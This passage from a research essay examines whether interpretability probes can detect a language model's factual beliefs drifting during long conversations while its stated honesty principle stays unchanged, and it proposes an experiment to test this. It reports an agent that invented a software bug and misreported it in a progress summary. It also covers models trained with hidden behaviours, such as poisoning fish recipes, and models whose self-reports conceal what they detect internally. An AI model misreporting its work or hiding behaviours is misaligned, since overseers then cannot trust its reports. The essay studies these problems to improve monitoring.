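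These experiments show that a model can access an earlier state, but to notice a change it would have to retrieve how it represented the claim at turn 1, represent the claim again now and detect the difference. The bread experiment comes closest, since the model seems to check a reply against the activations that preceded it, but it doesn't compare an old representation with a new one. None of these studies tested whether models make that comparison, with or without being asked. It is reasonable to guess that they don't, but it would be wrong to say that they can't because the earlier information is gone.

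### The same principle with different cases

A model could access its activations perfectly well and still find that it had kept to its principle. This is an argument about what a principle means, not an experimental finding. Take the principle "I do not assert falsehoods" and three claims, with invented results:

| Claim | Representation at turn 1 | Representation at turn 15 | Asserted at turn 15? |
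|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is larger than the sun. | False | False | No |
| Opening the heart chakra can close a wound. | False | True | Yes |
| A voltmeter can measure chakra energy. | False | True | Yes |

The model has broken its principle twice by the standard of turn 1 but not at all by the standard of turn 15, because the only claim it still represents as false is one it doesn't assert. If someone asks whether it has been truthful, the model may check its assertions against its current representations and correctly find no conflict.

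Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical view on which people answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether the claim is true. A model that worked this way would always report its current view and would have no reason to mention that the view had changed, so better introspection wouldn't solve the problem.

The argument depends on the model using the same representation to decide what to assert and to check what it has asserted. The results from Lampinen and colleagues are compatible with this, since their model's answers about chakras changed along with its factuality scores. The argument applies less well to the historical characters that Sturgeon and colleagues studied. If a model playing Darwin defends the aether while still representing the aether's existence as closer to false, it is breaking the principle even by its current standard.

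### Information that doesn't reach the answer

By default, the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied almost always denied an injection. The probability that it answered "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so a user would reasonably conclude that the model had detected nothing.

The researchers then used a logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into token probabilities as if it were the last layer. The difference between injected and normal runs appeared at around layer 48 of 64 and was largest at around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The last two or three layers then sharply weakened the signal.

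The final probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, with only 0.8% false positives, when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states. But the same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, sometimes more than they changed its answers about injections, so some of the effect may be general uncertainty.

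The Qwen model could also pick out some of the injected concepts from a list of nine. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald point out that steering may just make a concept's name more likely, without any recognition, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with content-agnostic detection. They also found signs of detection in their own models in trials where the models denied an injection. The odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal, then fell again near the output.

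Macar and colleagues found a possible cause in Gemma 3 27B. One set of features promotes "No" as the default answer, and features in earlier layers have to suppress it before the model can report an injection. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that training models to deny having thoughts also suppresses accurate reports. If so, a learned self-description could be one reason information about a change doesn't reach the model's answer.

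#### Representations that models can put into words

The most detailed evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They developed the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

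Here h is the activation at one layer. The matrix J describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. The norm step rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these word directions can account for. This component never made up more than 10% of the variation in activations.

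The J-space component had a large effect on self-reports despite being a small part of the representation. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its representation of that item with the representation of a different one. Swapping only the J-space component moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation, which accounted for about 93% of its variance, did so in only 5%.

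In another experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. The model was using correct information about the language to write while reporting the language incorrectly.

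This is good evidence that information can guide a model's behaviour without determining what it reports, but it doesn't show that the information is permanently hidden. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a passage with line breaks in the right places while no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and it answered correctly. What a model can report may depend on the question. A direct question about chakras would bring up how the model represents them, but a question about its principles might not.

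This explanation would therefore fit best if direct answers about chakras also stayed the same, but they changed in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed.

Gurnee and colleagues did not test a shift in factuality or ethics, and their lens finds only concepts that a single token can name. But when Claude played a character other than itself, the lens found words such as "fictional" in the J-space. A model's activations can therefore contain a sign that it is out of its usual character even when its reply doesn't mention this.

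### Training models to report more accurately

Gurnee and colleagues also showed that training a model to state principles can change what it does. They took transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on tasks, interrupted each one with a request to reflect, and trained the model to answer with the relevant ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, an agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. On a scale from 0 (admitting the bug was invented) to 1 (presenting it as real), the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

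Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection brought the score back up to 0.22. So training can make a learned statement of principle and the model's behaviour depend on the same representations. This doesn't show whether the two would stay connected through a long conversation.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to improve models' reports about themselves, using versions of Qwen3 14B with hidden behaviours, such as adding a poisonous ingredient only to fish recipes. For each version, they computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average activations on the data used to train the behaviour. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make the model's activations point partly along this direction while it answered general questions about itself.

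Pushing activations towards a behaviour can make a model perform it instead of describing it. For example, a model trained to switch to French might answer in French. The researchers therefore added a second training goal that kept the activations close to those of coherent English descriptions.

A newer method detected all seven hidden behaviours. An earlier method, which trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new models, had success rates from 0% to 100%. When it failed completely, it made up a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. The newer method roughly halved the overall rate of made-up behaviours.

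It is less clear that this is better introspection. The researchers choose the direction, and the training answers begin with an admission that something is unusual. But a random direction produced no correct reports, and some reports described broad misalignment that wasn't obvious from the training data, so the model wasn't just repeating its examples. The method needs the data that changed the weights, so in its current form it can't help a model report a shift that happens during a conversation.

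## Has the concept changed, or has the probe stopped working?

A flipped probe score doesn't by itself show that a concept has changed. Researchers fit probes in short contexts, where truth usually correlates with other things, such as what the model is about to say. In a long conversation, truth may no longer correlate with them, and the probe may then track one of them instead of truth. The checks so far make it unlikely that the factuality probe simply broke down in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, but they don't settle whether the model's representation of the facts changed or the probe was measuring what the model's current character would say.

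You could tell whether it is raining in London by counting the open umbrellas in the street. On a beach in August, the same count would be highest on the sunniest days. It would still be accurate, but it would no longer measure rain, and no amount of further testing in London would reveal the problem.

### What else could flip a score?

Suppose the probe classifies the heart chakra claim as factual at turn 15. The model may now represent the claim as a fact and rely on it, as the chakra case assumes. Or it may represent what a mystical healer would say, while the assistant's view remains available in some other form. Or the probe may always have measured something other than truth that coincided with truth in the probe's training examples.

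Von Klinski and colleagues tested three properties that a probe might track instead of truth. One was compliance with instructions, which misled most of the published probes. Another was likelihood, since a model trained to be honest usually gives true answers a higher probability than false ones. To separate likelihood from truth, they gave Llama 3.3 70B a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, then showed it examples that followed the rule, which made a false answer more likely than a true one to come next. A probe trained on the contrast between instructions to be honest and instructions to be dishonest then ranked true answers above false ones only 40% of the time. A probe trained on plain true and false statements still did so 98% of the time, so likelihood is a serious problem for some training sets and a minor one for others.

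The third candidate was the character's belief. The system prompt told the model to play someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, and who might or might not say so. The probe trained on plain statements scored only 62% here, while several other probes scored 100%.

A probe can pass these tests and still fail on other prompts. One published method asks the model "Did you lie?" after each answer and applies a probe to its reply. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, this method passed all three tests almost perfectly. But when true and false answers both followed a prompt to play a character with false beliefs, it ranked the true ones higher only 17% of the time. Some other confounder was affecting its scores, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that more exist.

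Lampinen and colleagues trained their main probe on opposite-day examples, which should have removed much of the effect of compliance and likelihood. Neither therefore explains the flips in their longer conversations very well. But opposite day reverses every answer, whereas a conversation about chakras changes the expected answers on one subject, so the training examples may not have covered this narrower kind of change.

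### True, given what has been said

A good truth probe should be somewhat sensitive to context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used pairs of sentences about a picture the model could not see. If one sentence says four children are playing in water, the claim that the children are wet should become more probable. They tested four ways of fitting a probe on Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

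The probes generally responded to related sentences, but they also often responded to context that should have made no difference, such as an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters. The kind of error depended on the layer, the model and the data.

Schouten and colleagues then moved the first sentence's activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the second sentence's score also changed. Their results suggest that the direction plays a part in how the model draws inferences from its context. This is some evidence that such probes measure a quantity the model uses, although the texts were short and the models were small by current standards.

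The experiment also suggests how the assistant's own earlier claims could flip the chakra scores. If the model treats those claims as premises, the claim about the wound follows from them, and the score from a probe that measures "true, given what has been said" would flip even though the probe still worked. The weak effect of the science-fiction stories would fit this explanation if the model doesn't take premises from openly fictional stories. This is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which tested it.

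### The case for role play

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. The swings during the scripted argument and the partial recovery after self-criticism would be odd if the scores reflected settled views. Replayed transcripts also shifted the scores about as much as replies the model wrote itself, so the model didn't have to arrive at the claims on its own.

Research on emotions shows how a representation could depend on the role in this way. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, varying the two speakers' emotions independently. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to compute separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. The direction for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turns was very similar to the one for the human's emotion during the human's turns. The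 directions for the current speaker and the other speaker were nearly perpendicular.

So the model seems to represent "the current speaker's anger" and "the other speaker's anger" rather than Claude's anger and the user's. When Sofroniew and colleagues replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic character names, they found much the same directions. If factuality worked like this, a probe fitted on an ordinary assistant's replies would measure what is true according to the current speaker, so its scores would change with the speaker. But facts may not work like emotions. Two people can easily have different moods, but a model would have to represent many more differences to keep a separate set of facts for every speaker.

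Sturgeon and colleagues also report evidence against a purely role-based explanation. They fitted a direction that separates false claims a historical character would have believed from false claims the character would have rejected. It was almost perpendicular to their truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, and they take this as a sign that the truth probe wasn't just detecting what the character would say. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and scores along perpendicular directions can still be correlated, depending on how the activations vary.

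The role-play tests by von Klinski and colleagues are stronger evidence because they show that a linear probe can separate the assistant's view from the character's, at least in a single exchange. Applying their best probe to the chakra transcript would test the role-play explanation. If the scores still favoured the true answers, that explanation would gain a lot of support, because the assistant's view would have been present throughout.

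However, role play and a changed concept are not always mutually exclusive. If a model answers every question about chakras in character, and would give the same advice to someone with a chest wound, it makes little difference to that person whether the model is playing a healer. The distinction does help predict what the model will do next, because a role should end when the conversation gives the model a reason to drop it, while a deeper change should persist.

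### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a way to look for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements are true. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. For each pair, the probe gives a probability to the statement (p⁺) and to its negation (p⁻), and training adjusts the probe to reduce this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

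loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could minimize this term by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confident outputs. A probe that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

A probe that gives 0.1 to the statement and 0.9 to its negation also has a loss of 0.01, so the loss doesn't show which end of the CCS direction means true. More seriously, many other properties switch between a statement and its negation, such as whether a healer would agree with it. A probe that measured the healer's agreement perfectly would have a loss of 0. Schouten and colleagues describe a similar theoretical result by Farquhar and colleagues, which shows that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss.

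Lampinen and colleagues trained 100 CCS probes on Gemma 3 and kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in an empty chat. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance even on generic questions. Testing them only in short contexts would not have revealed this failure.

However, CCS is a weaker method than the logistic regression behind the main results. With logistic regression, the generic questions kept roughly the same margin after both long conversations, so that probe had not broken down. This is the best available answer to the claim that probes stop working after enough text. But it can't rule out the role-play explanation, because the mystical healer character and the default assistant would give the same answers to most of the generic questions, such as those about the physics of sound.

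The generic scores weren't perfectly stable either. They shrank after the exchange of self-criticism, even though the answers stayed accurate. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that criticising itself may have made the model less confident in its next answers. If so, the probe detected a real change that the answers didn't show. The probe could also have become slightly less reliable, which would produce the same scores.

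### Can a probe measure beliefs at all?

Levinstein and Herrmann, as summarised by Schouten and colleagues, raised a more basic objection. A probe that has learned to recognise truth should also work on negated statements, but they found that CCS and another early truth probe failed to generalise to negated versions of the statements, even when the training data included negated statements.

They also argued that truth is hard to isolate as a feature. If most true statements in the training data are also widely believed, a probe can perform well by detecting what people commonly believe. Requiring the probe's scores to be coherent doesn't help much, because common beliefs are mostly coherent too.

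Later probes answer part of this objection. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their best probe on negated statements and on questions with forced wrong answers, and it passes tests that earlier probes failed. The conceptual part of the objection remains, because each new training set rules out only the confounders that somebody has thought of, and a long conversation may introduce others.

A probe's name can also suggest more than the evidence supports. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure behind the emotion directions with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. The original researchers had asked for stories that convey an emotion without naming it. In their example for "desperate", a man faces arrest, has lost his job, and his wife has left him. The story avoids the word but contains many others that tend to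 appear near it. Averages of the static vectors were enough to identify the emotions, even on new topics, so being able to read an emotion from a text doesn't show that a model represents more than static word vectors do.

Other tests of the emotion directions are harder to explain this way. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg. The score for "terrified" rose in the later layers. The factuality margin is also partly protected because it compares "Yes" and "No" after the same question in the same conversation, so a general rise in mystical vocabulary should affect both answers and mostly cancel out.

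The emotion study also shows that a probe can do well on held-out examples and still fail on ordinary text. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to build a probe for a character's lasting emotional state, including emotions that the character hides or has no occasion to express. On held-out dialogues, it chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. Held-out questions in an empty chat are a similarly limited test, so it matters that Lampinen and colleagues also checked generic questions inside the long conversations.

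### Do activations keep the same structure?

Activations change as a text gets longer. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured this in two language models reading ordinary text. The number of independent ways activations varied grew steadily through the text. The correlations between activations at different positions also depended on where those positions were in the text. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation.

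Lubana and colleagues use these results to criticise sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, each meant to stand for a concept, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Lubana and colleagues show mathematically that the usual training method assumes that the concepts at each token are independent of those at earlier tokens, and that the number of concepts stays about the same throughout. Neither assumption fits what they measured. Late in a text, when an activation holds more information than the permitted number of directions can capture, the autoencoder may assign different sets of concepts to two very similar activations.

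Lampinen and colleagues conclude more broadly that researchers shouldn't assume a feature keeps the same meaning throughout a conversation. The measurements in *Priors in Time* don't show this directly, because they cover the statistics of activations, not what any direction means. A labelled probe also relies on a different and simpler assumption than a sparse autoencoder does, namely that the line separating true from false at turn 1 still separates them at turn 15.

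Refitting the probe tests that assumption. Sturgeon and colleagues refitted theirs after further training and still found a rise in scores for historical falsehoods. Lampinen and colleagues did not refit their direction during the long conversations. Evidence from refitted probes therefore supports the studies of training much more than the studies of conversation.

Temporal Feature Analysis, the alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, could also help here. It splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from the preceding text and a part that is new. Researchers could check which part accounts for a flipped factuality score. If it was almost entirely the predictable part, the flip would look more like an effect of accumulated context than a new judgement about the claim.

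### Steering that works backwards

The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction, at the token just before Gemma 3 answers, that predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". Steering along it made the model say "Yes" more often to questions about chakras in an empty chat, but "No" more often at the end of the chakras conversation. For questions about consciousness, steering had similar effects in an empty chat and after the conversation.

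The reversal means that trying to correct a drifting model by pushing it along a fixed direction could make things worse in some conversations. It doesn't show that the factuality probe failed, because the researchers steered along a different direction and at a different token. They did so because the factuality scores came from the "Yes" or "No" itself, which is too late to influence the answer. For the same reason, no steering result confirms that the flipped factuality scores affected what the model said. Steering had consistent effects in the consciousness conversation, which is mildly reassuring about that conversation but not about the one on chakras.

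### Agreement with behaviour

If a probe measures something that the model uses, its scores should help predict what the model does with individual statements. They did in the study of historical characters, though the correlation of 0.21 explains only about 4% of the variance. The odds of a defence were 2.2 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the score, and the relationship was positive for 14 of the 15 characters.

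Claims that sound plausible might get higher scores and also be easier to defend, even if the probe had nothing to do with truth. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore also looked at how far training had moved each claim's score, and this too was correlated with whether the model defended the claim. The correlation is low partly because they sampled each exchange only once and recorded a yes or a no. With so few defences, even a perfect measure of the model's tendency to defend a claim would have had a modest correlation with the outcome.

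The relationship is real but weak, and the researchers found it in models they had trained to play a character and then challenged once. It suggests that truth probes measure something relevant to behaviour, but it doesn't justify trusting any single score at turn 15 of a conversation.

### A joint test for one principle

A better experiment would measure the principle, the concept and the reliability of the probe in the same conversations. Martorell and Bianchi have already used several of the necessary parts for moods, including deleted branches, readings before and after the question, neutral comparison questions and steering. Here is how a test of "I do not assert falsehoods" could work with the chakra claims:

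1. Fit a factuality direction on generic statements, including negated ones and questions for which a system prompt demands the wrong answer. Place each statement in a message before the model's answer and take the score at its last token, so that steering there can still affect what the model says. Then check the probe after long conversations about something unrelated, such as tax returns. If it fails there, it can't tell us anything about chakras.

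2. Take a baseline in an empty chat. Ask about the principle in several wordings, and ask about each chakra claim five times. Keep only the claims that the model judges correctly every time. This matters because Gemma 3 27B got 22% of the chakra questions wrong before any conversation had begun.

3. Have the model write its own side of several conversations in which the assistant gradually comes to vouch for chakras. For comparison, run conversations of the same length about the history of yoga, in which chakras come up often but the assistant never says that they heal anything.

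4. At chosen turns, copy the conversation, ask about the principle on the copy, and delete it. Repeat this many times, because a single matching answer proves little. If 96% of answers state the principle at both turn 1 and turn 15, for example, it takes about 120 answers at each turn to pin down the difference to within 5 percentage points either way.

5. Score the chakra claims on other copies, where nobody has asked about the principle. On a further set of copies, ask about the principle first and then score the claims, and do the same with a question about the length of the last reply. The comparison would show whether being asked about honesty pulls the model's representation back towards the facts.

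6. Score generic facts and some unrelated concepts at the same points, such as whether a sentence is about the past. If those scores also collapse or reverse, the conversation has disturbed the measurements in general.

7. Include new cases that nobody has mentioned. All of them should be false, but the mystical assistant should endorse only half. It might accept that a blocked heart chakra causes asthma, and reject the claim that the heart chakra is in the left knee. Pair every claim with its denial, and ask the model for a direct verdict on separate copies.

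8. Refit the probe at turn 15 on generic facts only, then score the chakra claims again.

9. Steer along the direction as the model processes the new cases, both in an empty chat and at turn 15, and compare the effect on its verdicts with the effect of random directions of the same size. The comparison is necessary. When Martorell and Bianchi tried 20 random directions in two small Llama models, the mood's own direction beat all of them in only four of eight pairings.

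The researchers should decide in advance how large a change counts as a flip and how small a difference counts as a stable principle. These are the main results they might get at turn 15:

| Stated principle | False claims the character endorses | Checks | What it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Cross to the factual side with both probes | Generic facts and control concepts hold, and steering works as it did in an empty chat | A dissociation |
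| Stable | Cross with the old probe only | The refitted probe still separates generic facts well | The old probe no longer measures factuality |
| Stable | Cross with both probes | Generic facts or control concepts fail too | No conclusion |
| Stable | Stay on the non-factual side | All hold | No dissociation in these conversations |
| Changed | Cross with both probes | All hold | Report and representation changed together |

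If only the effect of steering reversed, a dissociation would still be possible, but it would be unclear whether the model still used the direction in the same way. The model's direct verdicts would show whether a user could detect the change just by asking about the claims.

The test would also need to distinguish a change of concept from a change of role. One way is to score the same claims at turn 15 as statements by different speakers, such as the assistant, the user, and a doctor whom the user quotes. If the scores flipped only for the assistant's own statements, that would suggest that the model represents what its character holds to be true. Another way is to add a message that prompts the model to leave the role without mentioning chakras or asking it to criticise itself, such as a request for help with a spreadsheet. If the claims immediately returned to the non-factual side, the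 mismatch between the concept and the stated principle would have lasted only as long as the role.
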